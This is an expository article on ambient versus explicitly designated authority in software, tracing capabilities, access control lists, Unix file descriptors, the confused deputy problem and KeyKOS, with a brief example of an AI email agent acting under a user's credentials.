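# Ambient and explicitly designated authority in software, from file systems to AI agents

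## Naming a resource and being allowed to use it

A computer system can use ambient or explicitly designated authority to decide whether a program may act on something. With ambient authority, the system permits an action because of who the program runs as. For example, a text editor can open a letter because the person who started the editor owns the letter. With explicitly designated authority, the program supplies the permission as part of its request, by presenting a particular credential or a file that another program has already opened for it. Windows, macOS, Linux and the common phone systems all rely mainly on ambient authority to decide which programs may open which files.

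A system that receives a request must determine which resource the request refers to and what permits the action. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually settled at once. When someone clicks on a file and it opens, the click supplies only the file's name, and the permission comes from the account under which that person logged in.

### Terms

A *resource* is anything a program can act on, such as a file, a printer, a network connection or a mailbox. The part of a request that picks out the resource is the *designation*. *Authority* is the ability to affect the resource, and it can be indirect. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), a paper on access control, gives the example of Alice, who may read a system's password file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although the system hasn't given him permission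 to open it.

An *identity* is the label under which a system treats a program's requests, usually the account of the person who started the program. It works like the name on a club membership card. Reiher's *Access Control*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, describes a nightclub whose bouncer holds a list of approved members. The bouncer's list is an *access control list*, which is attached to a resource and sets out which identities may do what to it.

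Files on an ordinary computer work much like Reiher's club. When a program asks to open the file `/tmp/foo` for reading and writing, the operating system, the software that controls the machine's files and devices, identifies the account the program runs under. It looks for that account on the file's access list and checks that the entry allows both reading and writing. If it does, the operating system opens the file; otherwise, it returns an error. A program inherits the account of the program that started it, so nearly everything a person launches runs under that person's account.

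A *name* designates a resource but does not grant access to it. A street address is a name: anyone can write it on an envelope, but writing it does not unlock the front door. File paths and account numbers are names too. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay from Habitat Chronicles, describes paths as "highly forgeable". Paths have this property because they are text, and anyone can designate any file by typing the right characters.

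A *handle* is a reference issued by the system that both identifies a resource and permits its use. It is like a telephone call that a switchboard operator has already connected. Whoever holds the receiver can talk to the person at the other end without knowing the number, but cannot use that line to reach anyone else. The most common handle is the open file. On Unix systems, such as Linux and macOS, a program refers to an open file by a small number called a *file descriptor*, which points into a table that the program cannot edit.

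A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that designates a resource and authorizes specified operations on it. (The term does not describe how able a program is.) A capability works much like a cloakroom ticket, which identifies one coat and lets whoever presents it collect that coat without giving a name. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. Because a capability also specifies operations, a capability to read a file is different from a capability to write to it.

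In *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), Levy gives a one-line code example in which a program adds a record to a file by passing the file system a capability and the text of the record. The capability both identifies the file and shows whether the program may write to it. Levy notes that under access control lists, a user can try to name any object in the system, which then checks the list, whereas under capabilities, a user can name only the objects for which he or she already holds a capability. The user therefore cannot form a valid request for any other object.

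A capability, like a cloakroom ticket, both identifies a resource and grants access to it. Reiher and Levy, like many textbooks, compare capabilities to keys, but the comparison is slightly inaccurate because a key only grants access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that a person can hold a key without knowing which door it fits, and can point to a door without holding its key.

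### Copying a file with `cp` and with `cat`

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) applies these terms to a routine task, copying one file to another. A Unix user can do this with at least two different commands, each typed into the *shell*, the program that reads commands and starts other programs.

The first way is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell starts `cp` and passes it two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". These are names, which `cp` still has to turn into files. According to the `cp` manual page hosted by Arch Linux, if the destination file already exists, `cp` does the equivalent of calling `open()`, the standard request for opening a file, with the destination path, and gets a file descriptor back. The operating system runs the check against the user's account during that call.

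The second way is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The program `cat` copies its input to its output unchanged. The angle brackets are instructions to the shell. IBM's *Input and output redirection in the Korn shell or POSIX shell* explains that the shell looks for them before it runs the command and does not pass them on. The shell opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing, then starts `cat` with both files already open, without giving it either file name.

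Either way, `bar.txt` ends up with the contents of `foo.txt`. (The results can differ slightly. In the tutorial *Copying files in Linux*, a copy made with `cat` took the system's default permissions, so other members of the owner's group could change it even though they could not change the original.) Both programs copy the data through handles. The two cases differ in which program turns the names into handles, which determines how much authority each program must have before it starts.

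Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro ask what *least authority* each command needs, meaning the smallest amount with which it could still do its job. Because the user may give `cp` any two file names, it must be able to read and write any file that the user can. The shell cannot simply narrow this authority in advance, because it treats the arguments as plain strings. In `echo foo.txt`, for example, "foo.txt" is just text to print on the screen. `cat` needs only what an outsider would have guessed for both commands, permission to read one file and write another.

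Now suppose that each program ran with its least authority and no more, and that it had a fault or an attacker had taken it over. The possible damage would be:

- **`cp`:** it could overwrite, empty or delete any file that the user can change, and copy a private file to a place where other people can read it. It could do all this and still copy `foo.txt` correctly, in which case the user might notice nothing for weeks.
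- **`cat`:** it could put the wrong contents into `bar.txt`, or none at all. It could not alter `foo.txt`, which the shell opened only for reading, and it could not reach any third file.

The supposition is false of Unix as people normally run it. Both programs start with all of the user's authority, so a faulty `cat` could call `open()` on the user's private letters just as easily as a faulty `cp`, as Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out. They illustrate the excess with Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score to one file. A corrupted copy could also delete the user's files, search the user's email for something to sell and use the computer to forward spam. The comparison between `cat` and `cp` is therefore about how much authority each program needs. Because `cat` receives open files, a system could confine it to those files and it would still work.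 No system could do the same to `cp` without changing how `cp` learns which files to copy, which is why Miller and Shapiro wrote, "Not only does `cp` operate with all your authority, it must."

An honest mistake shows the difference as well as an attack does. Suppose a bug in `cp` garbles its second argument, so that it opens `tax.txt` where the user typed `bar.txt`. The operating system checks that the user may write to `tax.txt` and opens it. The user loses last year's tax return even though every check worked as intended. The same bug cannot occur in `cat`, which has no file name to garble. It could occur in the shell, where it would be as bad as in `cp`, because the shell still turns names into files with all of the user's permissions. But then only the shell, the program the user was typing into, has to handle file names correctly. In the style of `cp`, every program that takes a file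 name has to do so.

### Authority that a program does not choose

Miller, Yee and Shapiro define *ambient authority* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The "user" is whatever makes the request, usually a program rather than the person at the keyboard. They illustrate the idea with a world that has doors but no keys, where people present nothing at a door and it opens or stays shut depending on who they are.

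A program that calls `open()` specifies a path and whether to read or write, but the call has no place for a credential. The system grants or refuses the request based on facts about the account that the program did not choose and may not know. When `cp` opens `bar.txt`, it uses the user's authority over that file, but the request does not distinguish that authority from the user's authority over ten thousand other files.

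Habitat Chronicles gives the example of a person who clicks "Save" in a word processor. The operating system checks only that this person may write to the file. It cannot distinguish a write the person requested from one the program initiated by itself.

With *explicitly designated authority*, by contrast, the requester presents a particular credential or handle, and the system permits the action on that basis. `cat` reads through the descriptor for `foo.txt` and writes through the descriptor for `bar.txt`, so each request identifies the one piece of authority it uses.

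A request can also meet this definition by including a name and a separate credential. The authority is explicit because the requester chose the credential. But the credential still has to be matched to the name, and the two may have come from different parties, or the requester may try every credential it holds until one works. A handle needs no matching because it both identifies the resource and carries the permission to use it.

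The maxim *no designation without authority* holds that whatever lets a program refer to a resource should also carry the right to use it. Open files satisfy the maxim, but file paths don't, because a path names a file without granting the right to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro list the maxim among the seven properties they use to compare security models, and Habitat Chronicles credits the programmer Norm Hardy with a plainer version, "don't separate designation from authority".

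Following the maxim does not make a program correct, as the ruined `bar.txt` shows. It also does not keep grants small, since a handle to a whole disk would satisfy it. Nor can it eliminate names, because people will go on typing and saying them, as the user did even in the `cat` example by typing two. Some software must therefore turn names into handles, and a designer can only choose where that happens and how much authority that software must hold.

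An AI agent that handles email for a user raises the same two questions. Suppose the user types "forward Friday's invoice to Sam". A language model turns this into a function call whose arguments include an identifier for the message and an address for Sam, and ordinary software around the model carries out the call with a credential for the user's mailbox. The identifier and the address specify what to send and to whom. The credential authorizes the sending, and it would equally authorize sending a different message to a different person. In 2005, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro singled out the email client as the worst case among the programs that ordinary people run, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination.

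## Capability machines and Unix file names, 1966 to 1988

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many people shared one machine at once, each from a separate terminal. The operating system had to let them share some files and programs while preventing one person's mistakes from damaging everyone else's work. Designers developed two ways to do this, which were to give each running program a list of the things it may use or to give each file a list of the people who may use it. Unix, whose design Linux and macOS still largely follow, combined elements of both approaches.

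### Capability lists

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that nobody had yet built. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 book, describes the design. Each running program, or *process*, had a *capability list*, or C-list. Each entry identified one object, such as a segment of memory or a directory, and gave the operations that the process could perform on it. To use an object, the process gave the number of its entry. A process could use only the objects in its list, and it could not write new entries by itself.

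A process could also create a subordinate process with an empty list and copy chosen entries into that list. When debugging, a programmer could give an untested procedure access to only one scratch area, so that an error could not destroy the programmer's other work.

The first machines built on these ideas had mixed results. MIT students used a small system based on Dennis's design, with five typewriters as terminals, until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago tried to enforce capabilities in hardware but ran out of funding before it finished. At Berkeley, the designers of CAL-TSS hoped to serve several hundred users, but the project ended in 1971 when it was clear that the system would be too slow and do too little. Levy attributes much of the failure to the computer they had to use, which had very little support for memory protection. *Reflections on an Operating System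 Design*, a later retrospective on CAL-TSS, also reports serious problems in protecting the system's layers from one another once the designers added levels to the memory hierarchy.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, showed that one table could describe nearly all the schemes then in use. Each row of this *access matrix* stands for a *domain*, a context with its own set of powers, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Here is a small matrix for two people, three files and a compiler, which is a program that translates source code into instructions the machine can run:

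| | `debug.txt` | `STAT` | `BILL` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | read*, write | | |
| Ben | read | | |
| Compiler | | write | write |

Lampson's asterisk marks a right that its holder may copy into another row. Ann could therefore let the compiler read `debug.txt`, but her entry does not allow her to pass on write access.

The `debug.txt` column shows that Ann may read and write the file and that Ben may read it. This column is called an access control list when the system stores it with the file. The compiler's row shows that the compiler may write to `STAT` and `BILL`, and a system that stores this row with the compiler is storing a C-list. Lampson thought it impractical to store the whole table because most cells in a real matrix are empty, so a designer has to choose one of the two arrangements.

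The rows and the columns hold the same information, but a program makes its requests differently depending on which the system uses. With a list on the file, the program gives a name and the system adds the program's identity, which the program cannot forge. With a C-list, the program picks one of its own entries. Lampson also described a mixture of the two, which many systems used because checking an access list was likely to take more work. The program passes the identity check once and receives a capability that it uses for every later access. Lampson noted that, for files, people usually call this "opening a file".

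### What happens when a Unix program opens a file

In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974), Ritchie and Thompson described an operating system they had written at Bell Laboratories, which about 40 sites were using. Suppose Ann runs a program on it that needs to read `/ann/notes`.

1. The program calls `open()` with the path and a flag for reading. It does not supply a credential.
2. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, follows the path. The leading slash tells it to start at the root directory, where it looks up `ann`. It then looks up `notes` in the directory it has found. The process needs permission to search each directory on the way.
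3. The last lookup produces a number that leads to the file's *i-node*, a record of its owner, its permissions and its location on the disk. The i-node does not contain the file's name, and one file can have several names of equal standing.
4. The kernel compares the owner's number with the *effective user ID* of the process, the account number that it uses for permission checks. Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, gives the order. If the numbers match, the owner's permissions decide. If they do not, the kernel uses the permissions for the file's group when the process belongs to that group, and the permissions for everyone else when it does not. One account, the *super-user*, can read any file.
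5. The kernel records the open file in a table and returns a file descriptor that identifies the entry.

To get the contents, the program calls `read()` with the descriptor, an area of memory and the number of bytes to read. This call contains no path, and the kernel does not compare user IDs again. If the file's owner withdrew Ann's permission just after step 5, her program could still read to the end of the file.

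Unix contains both designs. `open()` relies on ambient authority, while `read()` and `write()` rely on a handle. A descriptor is much like an entry number in Dennis and Van Horn's list, because descriptor 3 refers to a file only through the table of the process that uses it, and guessing other numbers does not give the process any new files. But their list limited what a process could reach, whereas a Unix process can always call `open()` again to add any file that its user may use.

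### Inherited descriptors and borrowed identities

A Unix process starts another by making a copy of itself, and the copy shares all the files that the original has open. The copy can then load a different program, and those files stay open. To give `cat` its two files, the shell copies itself, and the copy opens the files and then loads `cat`.

In the 1974 version of Unix, a process could receive another process's descriptor only by inheriting it. Ritchie and Thompson pointed out that a *pipe*, a channel that carries data from one process to another, therefore worked only if a common ancestor of the two had created it. Later versions removed this limit by letting a process send an open descriptor to an unrelated process over a local connection. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, briefly covers this technique.

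Some programs need authority that the people running them do not have. Ritchie gives the example of a game that keeps its players' scores in a file. The game has to write to the file, but players who could write to it directly would cheat. The owner can solve this by turning on the game's *set-user-ID* bit. When a player starts the game, the game's effective user ID becomes the owner's, while its *real user ID* still identifies the player.

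The running game now has authority from two people. It inherited descriptors from the player, but whenever it calls `open()`, the kernel checks the owner's permissions. If the game lets a player choose a file name, it will open that file as the owner, whether or not the player has any right to it. Ritchie and Thompson expected such programs to look up the real user ID and do their own checking. For example, their command for creating directories ran as the super-user, and it checked that the person running it was entitled to create the directory before doing so. Safety therefore depended on whoever wrote each set-user-ID program remembering to include such a check and getting it right.

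An early Unix mail program ran as the super-user so that it could deliver mail into directories closed to other users. According to Ritchie, it used the same authority to read the file that the sender wanted to mail, so anyone could send themselves a copy of someone else's private file. Worse, an attacker could create a link named `.mail` in a public directory, point it at the system's password file, and mail a suitable line to that address. The program added the line to the password file, and the attacker could then log in as the super-user.

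Inherited descriptors also caused faults. In *File descriptor fun and games (setuid)*, Natalie (2023) recalls that an early version of `su`, which normally asked for a password before making someone the super-user, skipped this step if it could not open the password file. Users could cause this by opening every available descriptor before they started `su`, which inherited them all and had none left. Another incident happened at Johns Hopkins University, where Natalie was a system programmer in 1979. A user who did not want to see the output of `mount`, a program that attaches disks, closed descriptor 1, where programs send their ordinary output, before running it. Unix gives the lowest free number to the next file that a program opens, which was presumably the disk itself, and `mount` wrote its message over the block that describes the disk's layout. Descriptor 1 was still a valid handle,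 but `mount` relied on the convention that it led to the screen.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In about 1977, a fault much like the one in the mail program destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. Hardy's group also made it collect statistics in a file called `STAT`, in the compiler's own directory, so they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The billing file, `BILL`, was there too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open `BILL`, the system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

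Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program with authority from more than one source that is led to use the wrong one. In the matrix above, a compiler working for Ann can use two rows, hers and its own. When it asks to open a file, it identifies only a column. The system grants the request if either row allows it, and the compiler cannot specify which row it meant to use.

Hardy found no workable way for the compiler to check the file name. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. A rule against the name `BILL` would leave the other sensitive files there exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong when somebody else granted the license. To notice this, that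 person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

A narrower permission would not have solved the problem either. Suppose Tymshare had withdrawn the license and put the compiler on the access list of `STAT` alone. `BILL` would be safe, but a user could name `STAT` as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would destroy the statistics instead. The compiler must be able to write statistics to `STAT`, and an access list cannot distinguish those writes from writes of a user's debugging output. Hardy left it to his readers to show that access lists do not solve the problem, reminding them that `STAT` needs protection too.

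Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler would select its license before opening `STAT`, and its user's authority before opening the file for debugging output. If the user named `BILL` as the debugging file, the system would check only the user's own permissions and refuse to open it. The compiler now designated its authority explicitly, but still separately from the file name, so the programmer had to match the two correctly each time.

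This solved the problem with the compiler but failed as a general remedy, partly because some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities. A program might, for example, produce reports for a customer, read prices that belong to a supplier and keep a log for the company that maintains it. If it can choose only between "my own authority" and "my user's authority", it cannot specify which of the three to apply. The call also covered only files. Other parts of the system had their own mechanisms for granting authority, and Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to generalize the call to them and that the changes were not confined to one place.

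Meanwhile, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had grown. When Hardy last wrote it down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, because their authors might have relied on the system to refuse requests it now granted. Each new restriction broke other programs that legitimately needed the access it removed. Switching hats, or choosing which authority to act under, gave programmers one more thing to understand and did not shorten the rule.

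Hardy's preferred solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would write to each file through its capability, without handling file names. A user who had no right to write to `BILL` could not supply a capability for doing so. A bug could still make the compiler mix up its two capabilities, but a user could no longer cause the damage just by choosing a name.

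Some other program would still have to take the name that the user typed and convert it to a capability, using only the user's authority. In the lecture slides' Unix example, a small launcher does this by opening the debugging file and passing its descriptor to the compiler under an agreed number.

### KeyKOS

Tymshare began developing KeyKOS, an operating system of this kind, in 1975, and it went into commercial use in January 1983. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) uses "key" for capability. A KeyKOS program has no authority apart from its keys, and it has to identify the key it is using for every action. Any program that holds a key may send messages to the object the key designates, so the kernel does not have to find out which program is asking.

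Before they built capability systems, Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. In his 1988 paper, Hardy reports that the systems' performance was excellent and that they were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company that owned KeyKOS.

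Figures came later from Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, a group that included Hardy. A rewritten kernel had about 20,000 lines of code in the language C and could run in 100 kilobytes of memory. The group also built a version of Unix on top of KeyKOS, starting in 1990, and compared it with Mach 2.5, a rival system that could run the same Unix programs:

| Test | Unix on KeyKOS | Mach 2.5 |
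|---|---|---|
| Start and end a process | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 megabytes per second | 1.05 megabytes per second |
| Run a disk-access program | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

Hardy's "excellent" was right for only some operations, at least in this prototype. Bomberger and colleagues traced the slow opening of files to their decision to make each file's i-node a separate small process, which put four process switches into the loop that looks up names. The slowness came from how they had added Unix file names to KeyKOS, and it is not evidence that using a key is slow.

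### What people believed by 1988, and why they kept file names

Experts disagreed about capabilities in the 1980s. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's 1984 book, concluded that finding memory through capabilities was probably not inherently slower than the ordinary methods of the time. It also ranked two commercial capability machines, the Intel 432 and the IBM System/38, among the most complex computers in existence, and warned that this complexity gave designers more chances to make mistakes.

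In 1988 Paul Karger wrote that capability systems were fundamentally unable to solve the *confinement problem* of stopping a program from passing on what it has received. Miller and colleagues quote and dispute this claim, pointing out that Karger acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS had achieved confinement. Hardy, by contrast, thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and that designers who added them to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

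Unix had meanwhile shown how useful file names could be. A person can remember a name, share it or write it into a script, and it will still work next year if the file is still there, whereas a descriptor stops working when its process ends. Capabilities can last longer, but only if the system can store them protected from tampering. CAL-TSS could not do this, so it could not save its C-lists on disk. KeyKOS did it by saving the state of the whole machine, including every process and key, every few minutes. Names also let Unix programs refer to files and devices in the same way, so a program written to send its output to a named file could punch paper tape if the user typed `/dev/ppt`.

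Access control lists also made it easy to share a file with some people and not others. Ann could admit Ben and exclude Carol by adding only Ben's name to the list. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, any process could obtain another user's main directory, where each entry was either private or open to everybody. *Early Capability Architectures* points out that this did not allow Ann to admit Ben and exclude Carol. She could do it by having one of her programs hand Ben's program a capability, but her program then had to decide who should get one.

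Dennis and Van Horn recognized from the start that people would need names. Their directories paired each text name with a capability, and a process that wanted a file had to give both the name and a capability for the directory that listed it. A process could therefore use a name only in a directory it already held a capability for. Unix designers revived this arrangement decades later. KeyKOS also had directories, which its programs reached through keys.

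## The distinction is defined and tested by proof, 2003 to 2016

Lampson's access matrix made access lists and capabilities look like two ways of storing the same table. Many people in computer security concluded that the two were equivalent, and Miller and colleagues wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003 to persuade them otherwise. One researcher, David Wagner, let them say in a footnote that he had believed in the equivalence until one of them changed his mind. They also disputed the common beliefs that a capability system cannot stop programs from passing capabilities on and that nobody can withdraw a capability after giving it away.

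### Which way the arrows point

An access matrix shows who may do what at one moment. It leaves out the rules for changing its entries, such as who may add a row when a new program starts. Two systems can therefore start with identical matrices and differ as soon as someone creates or shares a file. Lampson proposed rules for changing the matrix, but most people remembered only the matrix itself.

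Miller and colleagues redrew the table's entries as arrows. Suppose Ann's program may read `debug.txt`. An access list keeps this entry with the file, so the arrow runs from the file to Ann. A capability list keeps it with the program, so the arrow runs from the program to the file. To read the file, the program has to start from its own end. Under an access list, it has no arrow to the file, so it needs a name from somewhere else, such as the shared tree of file paths. Under a capability list, the program already holds an arrow that both designates the file and carries the authority to read it.

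Access lists also make it hard to specify which programs get access, because each list must name whatever it admits. Programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep thousands of lists up to date, so in practice the lists name user accounts, which seldom change. A game of Solitaire therefore gets all of its user's access, because the lists have no name for that particular run of the game. Access lists could in principle identify single processes, as Lampson had suggested, but Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that did so.

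### Four models and seven properties

Part of the confusion came from the word "capability", which writers had used for three different things. Textbooks that begin with the matrix describe capabilities as its rows, without specifying how a program makes a request. Other writers compare them to keys, which people can copy and hand to anyone. In nearly all the capability systems that engineers built, a capability was a reference to an object, a bundle of data and code that responds to messages. In this *object-capability* model, a program can affect only the objects to which it holds references, and it can pass on a reference only by sending it in a message to one of those objects.

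Miller and colleagues compared these three models and access lists by seven properties. In the table, "open" means that the model leaves the matter unspecified:

| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Does designating a resource always convey the authority to use it? | No, and cannot | Open | No | Yes |
| B. Can a running program create new holders of authority? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
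| C. Does each holder manage its own authorities? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Can a holder of authority also be a resource? | Open | Open | No | Yes |
| F. Does passing on authority require access to the recipient? | Open | Open | No | Yes |
| G. Can programs create new resources to protect? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

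Properties B and G determine how finely a system can divide authority. The mechanism confusingly called "POSIX capabilities" lacks G, though G may seem too obvious to list. It is a fixed set of flags for Unix-like systems. One flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine, but no flag applies only to a single newly created file.

In February 2015, Jerry Leichter argued on a cryptography mailing list that Miller and colleagues had cheated a little by answering complaints about capabilities with clever extensions, without asking what such extensions could do for access lists. As he remembered it, the operating system VMS merged a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole system, so a list attached to a running program could take effect. Bill Frantz, who had worked on KeyKOS, replied that the paper used no extensions, because object-capability systems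 had existed since the 1970s. Leichter's example weakens the entries marked "in practice", because an access-list system can evidently base decisions on more than the user's account. It doesn't affect Property A, because a VMS program still has to name the file.

Frantz used Java to illustrate the object-capability model. He wrote that without the library classes that open files and network connections by name, a Java program can get a reference only by starting with it, receiving it or creating the object. Miller and Shapiro are stricter and exclude Java because its objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to one another, which breaks Property F.

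### Two questions to ask of any request

Properties A and D separate ambient from explicitly designated authority, and they give a test with two questions. Does the requester choose the authority that the request uses? If so, the request satisfies D. Does the designation of the resource itself carry that authority? If so, it also satisfies A. Here are three ways for a compiler to ask for write access to `BILL`:

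| Request | Chosen authority (D)? | Designation carries authority (A)? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Unix `open()` with the path of `BILL` | No | No |
| The name `BILL`, sent with a credential that the compiler picks | Yes | No |
| A write through a descriptor already open on `BILL` | Yes | Yes |

SPKI is a real example of the middle case. In SPKI, a program carries digitally signed certificates, each specifying a resource and the kind of access permitted. Changing the resource named in a certificate invalidates the signature, so every authority comes with a designation. But a designation can come without authority, because anyone can write down the name of a resource without having a certificate for it. A program that receives only a name must decide which of its own certificates to present.

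Suppose Hardy's compiler held two certificates, one for `BILL` from its owner and one from a user for the user's own directory, and the user named `BILL` as the debugging file. The system refuses the request if the compiler presents the user's certificate, but a compiler that tries each certificate in turn destroys the billing file, as it did at Tymshare. Property D makes it possible to choose the right certificate, but SPKI gives programmers only limited help in doing so, because it has no standard way to bind a certificate to the request it came with.

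A handle removes the decision, as it does in Hardy's preferred solution for the compiler. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) described Property A, without using that label, almost thirty years before Miller and colleagues did.

Websites often fail both questions. When a person is logged in to a bank, the browser may attach proof of the login to every request it sends there, including requests triggered by a page on another site. In an attack called *cross-site request forgery*, the other site supplies the designation, in the form of the address for making a transfer, and the browser adds authority that nobody selected for that request. *ACLs don't*, a paper on access control lists, traces the attack to a general fault in those lists, which cannot produce correct access decisions when more than two parties interact, because the system loses the information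 it needs as a message passes from one party to the next.

Miller and colleagues argue that A implies D, since a program that must designate a resource with its authority attached has thereby chosen the authority. The test therefore has no fourth case, A without D. Their table fits this poorly, because it lists "capabilities as rows" as a model that could have A but does not have D. If the implication is sound, no single system can match both entries.

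### Passing a capability on

Property A seems to have a price. If a reference carries permission with it, then whoever receives one could pass it to anybody, and secrets would leak. W. E. Boebert turned this worry into an attack in 1984. He imagined a computer with a low and a high level of secrecy. Programs at the high level may read low data but may not write it, because they could then copy secrets downward. The attack has three steps:

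1. A low program holds a capability to write to a low area of memory. It stores this capability in that same area.
2. A high program, which may read the area, reads the capability out.
3. The high program uses the capability to write secrets into the low area, where the low program can read them.

The attack works if a capability is a string of bits that a program can store like any other data. Some systems use long secret numbers as capabilities in this way, although designers have found ways to protect those too. But KeyKOS and most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data and use different operations to read each. On such a system, the high program can have permission to read data but not capabilities from the low area, so step 2 fails.

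More generally, Property F means that a program can send a capability only along a connection it already holds. If no chain of references links two groups of programs, neither group can give the other anything. Unix descriptors do not quite meet this standard, because an access list controls who may use the local connections that carry them between unrelated processes. Confining a descriptor therefore depends on that list being correct.

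Miller and Shapiro describe how a customer can use this to run a calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies only the program's code. The customer starts it and gives it the references it needs, none of which leads back to the manufacturer, so the calculator cannot send the customer's figures there. If the manufacturer instead supplies a calculator that is already running, the customer cannot tell what references it holds and has no such guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover covert channels, such as one program signaling another by slowing the machine.

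According to Miller and Shapiro, later writers kept citing the attack in Boebert's three-page paper as proof that capability systems could not confine anything, while Boebert himself wrote in 2003 that it was "no more than an offhand remark" and deferred to a 1987 paper by Kain and Landwehr. That paper supported its claim only by citing and summarizing Boebert. Fong (2006) still called the lack of confinement a common criticism of capabilities.

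The critics did have a practical point, because confinement that is possible in principle can still be difficult to check in a particular program. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy observed this in *Capability confinement by membranes* (2005) and proposed a *membrane*, an extension to the programming language that helps enforce confinement while the program runs.

### Taking a capability back

Suppose Ann wants to let Ben use `debug.txt` for a week. If she gives him a copy of her own capability, she cannot later delete it from his list, and he may have made more copies. Redell's solution, which Miller and colleagues repeat, is to give him something else:

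1. Ann creates a linked pair of small objects, a forwarder and a switch, and gives the switch her capability for the file.
2. She gives Ben a capability for the forwarder and keeps the one for the switch.
3. Ben sends his requests to the forwarder, which passes them through the switch to the file. He uses it just as he would use the file.
4. After a week, Ann tells the switch to stop, and it discards its capability for the file.

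Ben still has his capability, but it no longer gives access to the resource. Anyone he shared it with has also lost access, since he could pass on only the forwarder. This depends on Property E, because the forwarder must receive requests as a resource does and also hold authority of its own. A door key can do neither, so people who thought of capabilities as keys concluded that revocation was impossible.

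Redell acknowledged that running a separate program at every access would be far too slow for ordinary memory. He considered having the system itself follow a chain of small memory segments, to which each person who passed on access could add a link. This would fill the machine with tiny segments and slow down every access, and a user who mistakenly connected a chain to itself could send the system into an endless loop. He concluded that revocation should be part of the base system. KeyKOS later reduced the delay by remembering where its chains ended.

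Forwarders also make it harder to find out who has access. In 1984 Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone who could reach a compromised file. Miller and Shapiro point out that this list would omit Ben, because his capability is for the forwarder. Ann's use of a forwarder is good practice, but it would hide Ben from the officer.

*Capability Myths Demolished* did not persuade everyone. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In 2015 Peter Gutmann compared Miller and colleagues to people who defend monorails or communism with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Gutmann did not identify a mechanism that had failed, and KeyKOS had confined programs and supported revocation. But the paper is an argument about models and contains no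 measurements, and its claim that Property A prevents confused deputies had not been proved.

### A small language for comparing the two

In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk supplied proofs in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They designed a programming language with just enough features to express the problem. Each memory location holds a number, a true-or-false value or a reference. A *read reference* lets a program read a location, and a *write reference* lets it change one. Programs can also branch, loop and run commands in sequence.

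Each part of a program runs in a *region* that belongs to some principal, such as a user or the system. Principals have ranks, although two principals may be incomparable, and each location has an owner. If ρ is the principal for a region and O(r) is the owner of location r, the security policy is that the region may write to r only if

ρ ≥ O(r).

For simplicity, the policy does not restrict reading. Rajani and colleagues then gave the language two sets of rules, both of which enforce this policy:

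- **Access control:** a region may hold any reference. The system compares ρ with O(r) when the region tries to write.
- **Capabilities:** the system makes the comparison whenever a calculation in the region produces a write reference, and halts the program if ρ is too low. It needs no check at the time of writing, because the region could not have obtained the reference without passing one.

Under the capability rules, any region that obtains a write reference may use it, which is Property A. Rajani and colleagues say that both sets of rules satisfy Property D, because a region must always present a reference to write. That is generous to the access-control rules, under which anyone can put any write reference into a program and the region's rank decides whether it works. The reference therefore behaves much like a file path given to `open()`.

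They first prove that the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow. Access control also allows steps that the capability rules don't. For example, a region that may write to location `r1` but not to `r2` might run one line of code that stores a write reference for `r2` in `r1`. Access control lets the program finish, because the region has only recorded a reference that it can't use. The capability rules halt the program as soon as it produces the reference. Even so, a second theorem shows that neither set of rules ever lets a region change a location against the policy.

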